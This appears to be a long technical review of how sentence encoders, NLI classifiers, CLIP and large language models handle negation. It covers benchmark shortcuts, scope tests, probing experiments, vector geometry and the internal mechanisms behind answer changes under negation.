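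Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, extended the count to eight more datasets. They then compared RoBERTa's results on important and unimportant negations. These are four of the eight, with accuracy-like scores for three and the correlation with human ratings for STS-B:

| Dataset | Sentences with negation | Unimportant negations | Score, unimportant | Score, important |
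|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 16.0% | 63% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Quora questions | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 7.1% | 95.6% | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The largest drops are based on very few examples. Only about ten of the examined STS-B pairs had an important negation, compared with roughly 100 of the SST-2 sentences, where the drop was smallest. The shares of unimportant negations are more reliable. The share for STS-B also matters for sentence encoders, because researchers commonly rank them by their score on this dataset, and an encoder could ignore nearly every negation in it without lowering its score much.

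### New pairs with important negations

The 2020 study measured what the benchmarks had missed by taking 500 pairs from each NLI collection and adding "not" to the main verb of the text, the hypothesis (the sentence that may or may not follow from it), or both. People labelled the resulting 4,500 new pairs by hand. A classifier can't get the new labels just by flipping the old ones. For example, "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers". Negating only the hypothesis produces a contradiction, but negating only the text makes the pair neutral, because people who aren't working on computers may still be near them.

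The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy. For the last column, the researchers added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest:

| Collection | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary pairs with negation | New negated pairs | Most common label | New pairs after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8% | 78.1% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| Stanford NLI | 91.6% | 91.7% | 51.9% | 56.5% | 75.3% |
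| MultiNLI | 87.9% | 88.0% | 66.7% | 39.3% | 67.3% |

BERT scored lower on the new pairs, at 57.6%, 44.4% and 63.9%. On RTE and the Stanford corpus, both models did worse than a program that always gives the most common label.

Further training helped most where the labels were uneven. In the RTE pairs, "no entailment" is right 78.9% of the time, so a model could make most of its gain by learning to give that answer whenever it sees "not". The new MultiNLI pairs have the most even labels, and RoBERTa gained only about three points on them. The researchers suggest that these models may be unable to learn the finer points of negation in longer and more varied texts. Only around 1,050 new pairs were added to a corpus of more than 400,000, though the same number was enough for a large gain on the even bigger Stanford corpus.

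The new pairs also put "not" only at the main verb. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) took a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and these pairs, and tested it on negations that cover only part of a clause. The model did worst on negated quantifiers, such as "not all".

### The contradiction shortcut

For many NLI pairs, a classifier can guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Annotators asked to write a sentence that is definitely false often use a negation. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis are strong signs of a contradiction. Such cues were enough to classify more than half of MultiNLI and two thirds of the Stanford corpus correctly.

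Suppose the text is "Two children are playing in the park" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the park". A classifier that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody" gets this right. If the text is "The park is empty", the same hypothesis follows, but the classifier still answers "contradiction". An ordinary benchmark contains few pairs that would reveal this shortcut. In the version of MultiNLI used by *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs were entailments with one of the four words. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs that contained one.

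Hossain and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier attack that exploited the shortcut by adding negation words to hypotheses in the Stanford corpus. Accuracy fell to almost zero on pairs labelled neutral or entailment. Hossain's team considers such additions unrealistic, and adding "nobody" can also change the correct label.

Whether a classifier learns the shortcut depends on its training data. When "not" was added only to the hypothesis of an RTE pair, the correct label was "no entailment" in 91% of cases. A classifier using the shortcut would have scored about 91% on these pairs, but RoBERTa trained on RTE scored 51.4%. It seems to have ignored many of the negations instead.

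### Scope

A classifier must also get the scope of a negation right. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) tests this with 1,202 sets of six sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one noun, such as "horse" and "racehorse". If a cowboy fell off a horse, it doesn't follow that he fell off a racehorse. But if he did not fall off a horse, it follows that he did not fall off a racehorse. A negation elsewhere in the sentence doesn't affect whether the second sentence follows from the first, and two negations of the same event cancel out.

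The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, first after fine-tuning on general NLI data and then after extra training on pairs with a single negation. (Some examples are shortened.)

| First sentence | Does the "racehorse" version follow? | General NLI data | With single negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | no | 82.0% | 96.2% |
| He did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | no | 86.0% | 87.5% |
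| The cowboy, not very old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | no | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | no | 91.0% | 8.9% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | yes | 5.0% | 100% |
| He did not fall off a horse, but the event was not important | yes | 5.0% | 100% |

With two possible labels, 5% is far below chance, so DeBERTa was systematically treating the sentences as if the "not" were absent. A program that ignored negation would get the first four rows right and the last two wrong, for an overall score of 66.7%. RoBERTa's overall score was 65.8%, which could be mistaken for partial success without the scores for each row.

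After the extra training, DeBERTa reversed its answer when a negation affected the noun and mostly kept it when the negation didn't. But it also reversed its answer for double negations, perhaps because "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" contains the phrase it had learned to treat as a cue. When She and colleagues added training examples of all six kinds, both models scored 100% on nouns they had not seen in training. Training on the new pairs from the 2020 study had raised DeBERTa's scores on the last two rows to only 37% and 29%. The encoders can therefore learn this pattern, but they need examples of it. ScoNe covers little beyond "not" and this one kind of inference, so a perfect score doesn't imply that a model handles scope correctly in general.

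Nested negation remains difficult for much larger models. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was least consistent across rewordings of a problem when the problem involved nested negation, scoring 50% without examples or extended reasoning.

### Negation in a passage

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, tested whether models can infer what a negation implies in context. Workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and edited each in three ways. The first edit paraphrased the negation, for instance by replacing "uncommon" with "rare". The second changed its scope, so a passage in which both selling and transporting alcohol became illegal might now say that transporting it remained legal. The third removed the negation. The workers then wrote questions about what the passage implied and answered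 them for all four versions, which gave 14,182 question-answer pairs.

Accuracy counts every answer separately. Group consistency counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions, so a model that ignores the edits scores poorly:

| Model, fine-tuned on CondaQA | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| Model that sees only the question | 52.3% | 11.8% |
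| BERT-large | 46.3% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 13.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 57.1% | 18.0% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

BERT and RoBERTa had learned almost nothing useful from the passages. Negation can't be the only cause, because many questions need common sense and the passages average about 130 words. The results for UnifiedQA, which had already been trained on 20 question-answering datasets, are easier to interpret. When it had answered a question correctly for the original passage, it was also correct after the scope of the negation was changed in 91.0% of cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 63.2% of cases where the answer changed.

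### Affixes and other cues

Most attempts to improve these models have concentrated on "not" and "never". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, a study from September 2026, compared them with affixes, as in "unhappy" or "careless", and phrases such as "no longer". They collected 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia and trained models to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. This is an extra stage before fine-tuning. They made four versions of each model, one for each type of cue and one for all three together. The table compares the original models with the best of the four:

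| Benchmark | Simple baseline | BERT-large | With extra training | RoBERTa-large | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA | 47.8% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.1% | 68.0% |
| NeQA (negated multiple-choice questions) | 50% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 42.0% | 51.0% |
| NevIR, each query counted separately | 50% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| NMoNLI (one negation that affects the noun) | 50% | 6.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
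| ScoNe | 66.7% | 62.8% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 64.6% |

(The baselines are the most common answer for CondaQA, ignoring negation for ScoNe, and guessing for the rest.)

For the last two benchmarks, the models learned NLI only from the Stanford corpus, where 1% of sentences are negated. Tan and Blanco point to RoBERTa's gain of more than 200% on NMoNLI, but the model still gets almost four in five examples wrong. On ScoNe, every version still scores lower than a program that ignores negation. Fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own training examples instead gives accuracies above 99%, so the fine-tuning data matter far more than the extra stage.

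Negation-specific training also accounts for less of RoBERTa's improvement on CondaQA than the table suggests. As a control, Tan and Blanco gave the model extra training on affirmative text, using the ordinary task of judging whether one sentence follows another. That alone raised its score from 54.1% to 63.9%, about ten of the 14 points of improvement. The same control didn't help BERT, and it sharply lowered the scores of some other models.

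Affixes were the hardest cues for the original RoBERTa, which answered 51.3% of CondaQA questions about them correctly, compared with 57.2% for single words such as "not". Training on affixes also gave the best CondaQA result, 68.0%, while single words gave 65.2% and phrases 65.4%. Tan and Blanco suggest that variety helps, since their data contain 167 different affixal cues, whereas "not" alone makes up 42% of the single-word examples. When they used only six cues of each type, equally often, RoBERTa's scores were 66.4%, 66.1% and 65.8%. These scores fit that explanation and leave little advantage for affixes themselves. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) had already reached 67.3% with RoBERTa, using the same kind of training with only "not", "n't" and "never", so the best affix result is just 0.7 points higher.

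## Why opposite sentences get similar vectors

The failures have two possible explanations. The encoder may lose the negation, so that nothing in the vectors distinguishes "The flight was cancelled" from "The flight was not cancelled". Or the vectors may contain the negation, but what the two sentences share outweighs it in the cosine. A user can recover the negation only in the second case, for instance by training a classifier on the vectors.

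An outweighed signal can be very small. Suppose a sentence has the vector t + p and its negation has t − p, where t is what they share and p, at right angles to t, is the polarity. Then

cos(t + p, t − p) = (‖t‖² − ‖p‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖p‖²) = 1 − 2r

where r is the polarity's share of the vector's squared length. A cosine of 0.94 means that r is 3%, yet a classifier that measured only the direction of p would make no mistakes. If the negation were missing, r would be 0 and the cosine would be 1. Real cosines between a sentence and its negation are often so close to 1 that they fit either explanation.

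### What training rewards

Most methods of learning word vectors rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. For example, both "hot" and "cold" can complete "The soup is too ___."

BERT is trained to fill in blanks in sentences. It scores each candidate word by taking the dot product of h, the vector at the blank, and the vector it stores for that word. Whenever "hot" is the right answer, training moves the stored vector for "hot" towards h. If "cold" is the right answer in similar blanks, training moves its vector in a similar direction, which makes the two words' vectors more alike.

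The contexts of "hot" and "cold" are not identical, since only hot soup burns your tongue. This fits Luisto's finding that cosine hardly separated antonyms from synonyms, although a small neural network could partly tell them apart. Well before BERT, *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) proposed a distributional account of negation.

Human similarity ratings may also contribute. Cao argues that the STS scale mainly measures topic. In Cao's tests, negated pairs scored about as high as pairs that raters had placed at 3 to 4 on the scale, meaning roughly equivalent apart from some detail. Cao sees this as consistent with the scale, because negating a sentence keeps its topic and syntax and changes one thing.

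But the scale can't explain why an encoder would rate a negation as more similar than a true paraphrase. An encoder that matched the ratings perfectly might give the negation a 3, but it would give the paraphrase a 5. The ratings also provide little training on negation. The counts by Hossain and colleagues imply that only about three sentences in 1,000 in the standard STS dataset contain a negation that matters to the rating.

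Contrastive training offers a better explanation, because it mostly compares a text with unrelated ones. Take a batch of 64 pairs in which a sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with its match and 0.2 with each of the other 63 texts, and let the constant τ be 0.05. The loss is

log(1 + 63 · e^((0.2 − 0.8)/0.05)) ≈ 0.0004

The loss is almost zero, so training barely changes the encoder, even if the encoder ignores every "not". Adding the sentence's negation to the batch, with a cosine of 0.9 to the sentence, raises the loss to about log(1 + e²), or 2.1. The loss stays high until the match is closer to the sentence than the negation is.

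Some training pairs, such as questions and their answers, may even pull opposite sentences together. A sentence and its negation can both answer the same question, so training can move both of their vectors towards the question's vector. Chiang and colleagues tested question-and-answer encoders of this kind.

There is little direct evidence for this cause. The closest to an experiment is work on searching for one side of an argument, in which Instructor-XL made many more stance errors when fewer of its training examples included an argument from the wrong side of the same claim. Because that result is about stance, a proper test for negation would still need to train the same encoder on the same texts with and without negated sentences in the batches.

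### Averaging the token vectors

Pooling would bring opposites together even if training did not. Suppose a sentence has eight tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their sum, a, has length √8. (Using the sum instead of the average doesn't affect the cosine.) Adding "not", with a ninth perpendicular vector n, gives a + n, which has length √9. The cosine is

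a · (a + n) / (√8 × √9) = 8/√72 ≈ 0.94

A paraphrase that keeps four of the eight tokens and replaces the rest has a cosine of 4/8 with the original. The same method gives the other values:

| Change to the sentence | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| Add "not" | 0.94 |
| Replace one word with its antonym | 0.88 |
| Replace one word with a synonym | 0.88 |
| Paraphrase, keeping four of eight words | 0.50 |

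A paraphrase would score higher than the negation only if it kept all eight words and just changed their order. The problem is worse for longer sentences. A 20-token sentence still has a cosine of 0.98 with its negation after "not" is added.

In this example, the sum still includes n, the vector for "not", so a classifier could detect the word every time. But averaging removes information about which word "not" applies to. "The dog did bark but the cat did not sleep" and "The dog did not bark but the cat did sleep" contain the same words, so their averages are identical.

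BERT differs from this example in two ways. First, its token vectors are not perpendicular. *Polarity inversion operators in PLM* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2025) found that two different tokens from the same sentence had an average cosine of 0.50 in BERT-large. If every pair of tokens in the example had that cosine, the sentences with and without "not" would have a cosine of 0.99 instead of 0.94.

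Second, adding "not" also changes the vectors of the other tokens. Attention heads are the components through which one token's vector influences another's. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes research in which several of BERT's heads, even before fine-tuning, consistently linked the words inside a negation's scope to the negation cue. In BERT-large, however, the change is small. Kletz and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.96 between a verb's vector in an affirmative sentence and its vector in the negated version.

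How much such small changes affect the average depends on their directions. Suppose that each of the eight perpendicular vectors in the earlier example, leaving out "not" itself, changes just enough to have a cosine of 0.96 with its earlier version. If the changes go in eight unrelated directions, the old and new averages also have a cosine of 0.96. If the changes all go in the same direction, they add up, and the cosine falls to 0.77. An encoder could therefore make a negation change the average substantially by shifting every token's vector in the same direction.

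*Probing with Noise* (2022) suggests that max or min pooling, which takes the largest or smallest value in each dimension instead of the average, might better reveal a change that affects only a few token vectors, but it did not test this.

### Probes and their controls

To check whether vectors contain some piece of information, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors without changing the encoder. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information it can use. That may not be the information the researchers meant to test for, so probing experiments need controls.

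Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) built a probe for negation in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. Each sentence contained two verbs and one "not", as in "The professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". The probe took the sentence's vector and one of the verbs as input and predicted whether that verb was negated. Since every sentence contained "not", detecting the word did not help with the prediction.

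A program generated the sentences, which kept word choice from revealing the answer. It put adverbs such as "actually" before the verbs so that "not" was sometimes separated from the verb it negated. The test sentences used adverbs that had not appeared in training. The researchers also ran the probe on averaged word vectors, which contain no information about word order. If the probe had done well on those, something other than the negation would have been revealing the answer. The probe also had to fall to chance when random vectors replaced the sentence vectors.

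A second probe tested roles, by asking whether a given noun was the one performing a given action. Chance is 50% on both tasks:

| Encoder | Training | Negation | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word2vec vectors | predicting nearby words | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | predicting neighbouring sentences | 74.7% | 63.2% |
| Skip-Thought, forwards only | predicting neighbouring sentences | 96.6% | 62.3% |
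| InferSent | natural language inference | 97.2% | 50.1% |
| SDAE | restoring altered sentences | 99.0% | 63.7% |

Averages of fixed word vectors therefore don't contain the information about which verb is negated. The other encoders process words in order, and most of them preserved this information in a single vector, even though two of the three best had no training on contradictions. The Skip-Thought result also suggests that learning from context doesn't by itself erase negation.

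Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these encoders link "not" to the next verb rather than learning its scope. This might explain why the version of Skip-Thought that also processes sentences backwards did worse, since the verb then comes before "not". The low scores on roles show that the vectors did not fully encode who did what.

Negation also affected the cosine in at least some of these older encoders. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), a report on a competition for encoders trained on natural language inference, found that sentences sharing more structural features had higher cosines, and that this was clear for negation. The comparison did not include paraphrases in different words, so it can't show whether negation would have affected the cosine more than a change of wording.

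A probe's success can also be misleading. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) repeats Hewitt and Liang's warning that a powerful probe can learn the task itself without using the information in question. It therefore compares BERT with averaged GloVe vectors to estimate how well a probe could do from topic alone. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) objects that some probes train on 100,000 examples, and that success after so much training may show only that a classifier can learn the property from the vectors, not that the encoder represents it directly.

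### Probing BERT and RoBERTa

Kletz and colleagues found traces of "not" in the vectors of other tokens in BERT and RoBERTa. To see whether this was special to negation, they repeated the test on RoBERTa-large with ordinary words. The probe detected "big" with 75.2% accuracy, "often" with 77.1%, "house" with 79.1% and "wrote" with 81.2%. "Not" scored 76.6%, so it leaves about as much trace on its neighbours as these words do, even though it reverses the meaning of a sentence and "big" usually doesn't.

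The traces were slightly stronger inside the scope of the negation, where accuracy was about three points higher than for tokens outside it at the same distance from "not". But the ordinary words produced similar gaps, of one to six points, between tokens in the same clause and tokens in other clauses. The models may therefore just be tracking where clauses begin and end.

A harder test examined whether the models use negation to predict grammar. English speakers say "I didn't see anyone" but "I saw someone". Kletz and colleagues hid such words and used a probe to predict from another token whether the hidden word was from the "any" or "some" group. Accuracy ranged from 57% for RoBERTa-base to 69% for RoBERTa-large. In RoBERTa-large, the probe was 8.7 points more accurate with tokens inside the negation's scope than with tokens outside it at the same distance, so the effect of negation went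 beyond recording which words were present. In RoBERTa-base, the difference was only 1.4 points.

The strongest evidence that embeddings encode negation but other information outweighs it comes from verbs in BERT-large. In 2025, Kletz and colleagues trained a probe on verb vectors from about 11,700 sentences, half of them negated. The probe detected negation about 96% of the time on verbs it had not seen. Yet the same vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the affirmative and negated versions of a sentence.

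### Negation as an operation on vectors

If encoders represented negation in a systematic way, one fixed operation should turn any sentence's vector into that of its opposite. The simplest candidate is adding the same difference each time. Zhu and de Melo tested this with analogies:

- A: There is no deer jumping a fence
- B: A deer is jumping over the fence
- C: There is no boy hitting the football
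- D: A boy is hitting the football

If the difference between sentences A and B carries over to C and D, v_B − v_A + v_C should be closest to v_D. The alternatives were five damaged versions of D, with words deleted, hidden, reordered or negated, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Accuracy was 24% for BERT-base, 36% for BERT-large, 46% for RoBERTa-large and less than 1% for Sentence-BERT.

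Sentence-BERT's poor score is evidence against a single difference that works for every sentence, but it does not show that the vectors fail to represent negation. Models trained on inference data were especially likely to choose "A boy is not hitting the football", which is the wrong answer to the analogy but means the same as sentence C. Sentence-BERT may have placed C so close to this paraphrase that adding the difference between another pair's vectors could not move it away.

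In 2025, Kletz and colleagues tried a more flexible operation, training a small neural network, the Negator, to convert a verb's vector in an affirmative sentence into its vector in the negated one, and a second network to do the reverse. On unfamiliar verbs, the polarity probe classified 99.9% of the converted vectors as having the new polarity. BERT-large's prediction from the converted vector matched its prediction from the real one more than 80% of the time.

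The Negator moved the vectors towards the right polarity but also damaged other information. Its output was less similar to the real negated vector (cosine 0.79) than the affirmative vector it started from (0.96 on average).

In logic, negating a statement twice restores it, but when the Negator was applied to an already negated verb, the probe still classified the resulting vector as negated. Kletz and colleagues conclude that BERT-large represents negation only partially, more as a matter of degree than as an either/or property. However, they had trained the Negator only on affirmative verbs, so the result may reflect that training more than how BERT represents negation.

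They also applied the Negator to BERT-large's predictions. For "A beagle is not a type of ___", the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.83. Applying the Negator once to strengthen the negation lowered this to 0.72. After five applications, the top word was "person", which makes the sentence true. But "Birds cannot ___" became "Birds cannot property", so pushing the vectors far enough to change the answer also damaged the grammar.

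*Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2024) uses an operation of this kind on whole sentences, to represent Reddit comments that disagree with a post. It fits a matrix A and a vector b so that A·v + b approximates the vector of a sentence contradicting the one with vector v. The result had an average cosine of 0.79 with the vector of the real contradiction. Reversing the sign of v gave −0.12, which implies that leaving v unchanged would have given +0.12, oddly low for two sentences about the same scene. People had also written the contradictions freely, so the operation may have learned what such contradictions typically look like instead of how "not" works.

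### A "not" direction in CLIP

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether negation is missing or outweighed. It studies CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. For the query "no cat", an image without a cat should score higher than one with a cat. Across many kinds of object, this happened in only about 11% of comparisons. The rankings of images for "a cat" and "no cat" were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.94.

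For each object, they then subtracted the text vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62, whereas random directions would average about 0. CLIP's text encoder therefore has a fairly consistent direction for "not". When they ranked images by that direction alone, an image without the object ranked above one with it 70% of the time.

To see why this signal has so little effect, they split each query's vector t into two parts. One part points along the vector for the object itself, and the other, t⊥, is perpendicular to it. They then increased the weight of the perpendicular part:

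t_λ = t_object + λ · t⊥

At λ = 1, the ordinary setting, about 12% of comparisons were correct. Raising λ increased this to about 66%. The negation was already present at λ = 1, but the object's name outweighed it.

But 66% is still low. When the query simply named an object, CLIP could tell images with the object from images without it 88% of the time, and a perfect negation signal should have come close to that figure. The signal is therefore weak as well as outweighed. For "neither a cat nor a dog", the perpendicular part ranked the right images first in only 17% of comparisons. It mostly favoured images that contained the animals, so increasing its weight could not help.

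Findings about CLIP may not all apply to sentence encoders, because CLIP is trained to match captions to pictures, and captions seldom mention what a picture doesn't show. The detailed analysis also covers only one version of CLIP.

### Whether cosine is the right measure

If vectors contain negation but their cosine hardly reflects it, cosine may be partly at fault. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) question the assumption that close vectors contain similar information and distant ones do not. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, by the special token's vector and by a random token's vector, then trained simple probes on each representation for 216 language tasks.

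In Electra and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, the average of the token vectors was almost perpendicular to the special token's vector, yet the two performed about equally well on the tasks. In a multilingual version of RoBERTa, the two vectors were very close but performed very differently. A system trained to detect phrase structure from one kind of Electra vector could also detect it in the others. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of many dimensions, which cosine similarity can't detect because it treats every dimension alike.

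The experiments did not test negation, and they compared the average of a sentence's token vectors with the vector of its special token, which nobody would normally do. The models also had not been trained to make cosine similarity meaningful, so the criticism applies most strongly to raw BERT-type models. Contrastive training optimises cosine directly, so a search engine that uses cosine with a contrastively trained encoder is using the vectors as intended.

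However, the numbers in a vector need not count equally. In the two-number pizza example, the opposite had a slightly higher cosine with the original than the paraphrase did. If the second number counts three times as much, the vectors for the original, the opposite and the paraphrase become (4, 3), (4, −3) and (2, 6). The opposite now scores 0.28 and the paraphrase 0.82. Reweighting adds no information, so it works only if the vectors already encode the negation. Cao hypothesizes that current encoders' vectors do contain a broad range of information but give too little weight to negation.

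The evidence supports the view that BERT and RoBERTa encode negation, although it comes from single tokens, not pooled sentence vectors. Averages of fixed word vectors lose track of which word "not" applied to, and no weighting can recover it. The encoders that people now use for search probably fall in between. In Frias's tests, the best ones did encode the difference, but the weakest stayed near chance even with word overlap held constant, so their vectors may not contain the negation.

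## Whether the failures persist in larger language models

Generative language models produce text, so researchers test them on negation by asking questions and looking for wrong answers, rather than for small distances between vectors. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier research in which Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

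A model can get negated questions wrong because it answers "yes" to nearly everything, rather than because it ignores negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there. On valid inferences, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 99.7% of the time when the question was affirmative and 16.0% of the time when it was negated. It was also right only 3.0% of the time on affirmative questions whose answer was "no", which shows that it was saying "yes" to nearly everything. Its low score on negated questions is therefore not enough to show that it ignores negation.

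### When larger models did worse

Larger models usually do better on language tasks, but in 2022 and 2023 researchers found that negation could be an exception. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to Hasan and colleagues' summary, larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, and only training on instructions eased the problem. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes similar results, with larger models worse at following prompts to answer a question incorrectly.

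*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) explains how performance on negated questions can change with model size. Its dataset, NeQA, consists of multiple-choice questions that contain a negation. The paper splits the task into answering the question and understanding the negation. Question answering improved steadily with scale, while understanding of negation stayed low and then rose sharply.

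A simplified calculation shows the effect of combining them. Suppose each question has two options. Let q be the chance that the model knows the answer to the affirmative question, and u the chance that it takes the negation into account. It gets the negated question right if it does both or neither:

accuracy = q · u + (1 − q)(1 − u)

With invented values, accuracy first falls and then rises:

| Model | q | u | Accuracy on negated questions |
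|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.1 | 42% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 26% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |

The medium model does worse than the small one because it can answer more of the questions correctly without the "not", but still gives the same answers when the "not" is added. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of model size on NeQA accuracy depends on the prompting method and model family. With the weakest of these, accuracy fell as models got larger. With stronger ones it fell and then rose, and with the strongest it rose throughout.

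*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found the same kind of reversal on six of eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the curve of performance against model size U-shaped or flat on all eleven. Many of the tasks did not involve negation, however. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest, also reports the opposite pattern on one task, where models improved with scale and then got worse.

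*This is not a Dataset* (2023) tested the largest open models of its time on about 400,000 true or false sentences, two thirds of which contained a negation. The models classified affirmative sentences well but struggled with negative ones. Fine-tuning helped, but the improvement did not generalise well.

By April 2026, leading models rarely made mistakes on simple negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* includes 350 pairs of questions such as "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?", each asked after a short set of premises. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered both questions correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs.

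Very small models still resemble the early part of the curve. Tan and Blanco found that the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 38% on NeQA, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the three-billion-parameter version scored 63%.

### Repeating the original answer

Results on open questions are less favourable. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give a different answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested eight models on such questions in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026).

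The questions came from six existing benchmarks: two on facts, two that require reasoning over supporting text, and two about images. A program negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked the negated questions and rejected 17%, which left 105,048 pairs. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which can mean "at no time" rather than just "not".

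The main measure covers only questions whose original version the model answered correctly:

answer change rate = (correct answers that change under negation) / (correct answers)

If the answer changed, they also checked whether the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as a city. They used GPT-5.6 Luna for these judgements too, and its output matched the majority judgement of three human annotators on 96% of a sample.

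| Model | Original questions right | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
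| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

(Llama and OLMo took only the four text benchmarks.)

Every model repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases. Larger Gemma models did better, but not consistently. On one of the reasoning benchmarks, the share of answers that changed was nearly the same at 12 billion parameters (42.3%) as at 27 billion (42.9%). On the other, it fell from 66.4% to 50.4% between the two smaller models, then rose to 70.1% for the largest. Comparisons between models are rough because each model answered a different set of questions correctly.

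The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied. A simplified account of how a language model chooses an answer shows why this might happen. The model gives each candidate a score, called a logit, and picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by m, and adding "not" shifts the comparison towards "Paris" by d. The answer changes only if d is greater than m. If d is 5 for every question, adding "not" changes the answer when the lead is 3 but not when it is 8.

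Models also give some answers to negated questions more often than others. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital does well when the country is Spain and badly when it is France. The change rate was lower when the answer to be excluded was the model's most common one in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare.

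### What happens inside the model

To see how "not" takes effect, Yoon and colleagues compared the vectors at the last token of each question with and without the negation. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the difference between the two vectors pointed in a similar direction across questions, with an average cosine of 0.853 to the mean difference. They call this shared direction the negation signal.

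The researchers tested for a single signal by subtracting the mean difference from the vector at one layer, using questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer. Gemma returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they reran it without the subtraction. At the layers used for this comparison, the rate rose from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen and stayed at about 20% in Llama, although an earlier layer had more effect in Llama. The evidence for a single signal is therefore strongest for Gemma.

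The signal does not contain the new answer. It leads to several changes in later layers:

- Attention heads that look up the original answer take less information from "Spain", which weakens "Madrid".
- Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some neurons raise particular cities, such as "Paris".

These neurons tend to raise the same few candidates whichever answer the question excludes, which explains why a favourite can get in the way.

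The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are smaller. Adding "not" to the question reduced the share of attention that one attention head in Gemma gave to words like "Spain". The share fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the answer changed, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the suppression and the neurons' changes in 606 cases where Gemma had repeated its answer. Gemma still repeated it in 57.6% of them, so weak correction explains only some of the failures. They also found no evidence that the heads that look up the original answer supported it more strongly in the failures, so the link with confidence remains a correlation.

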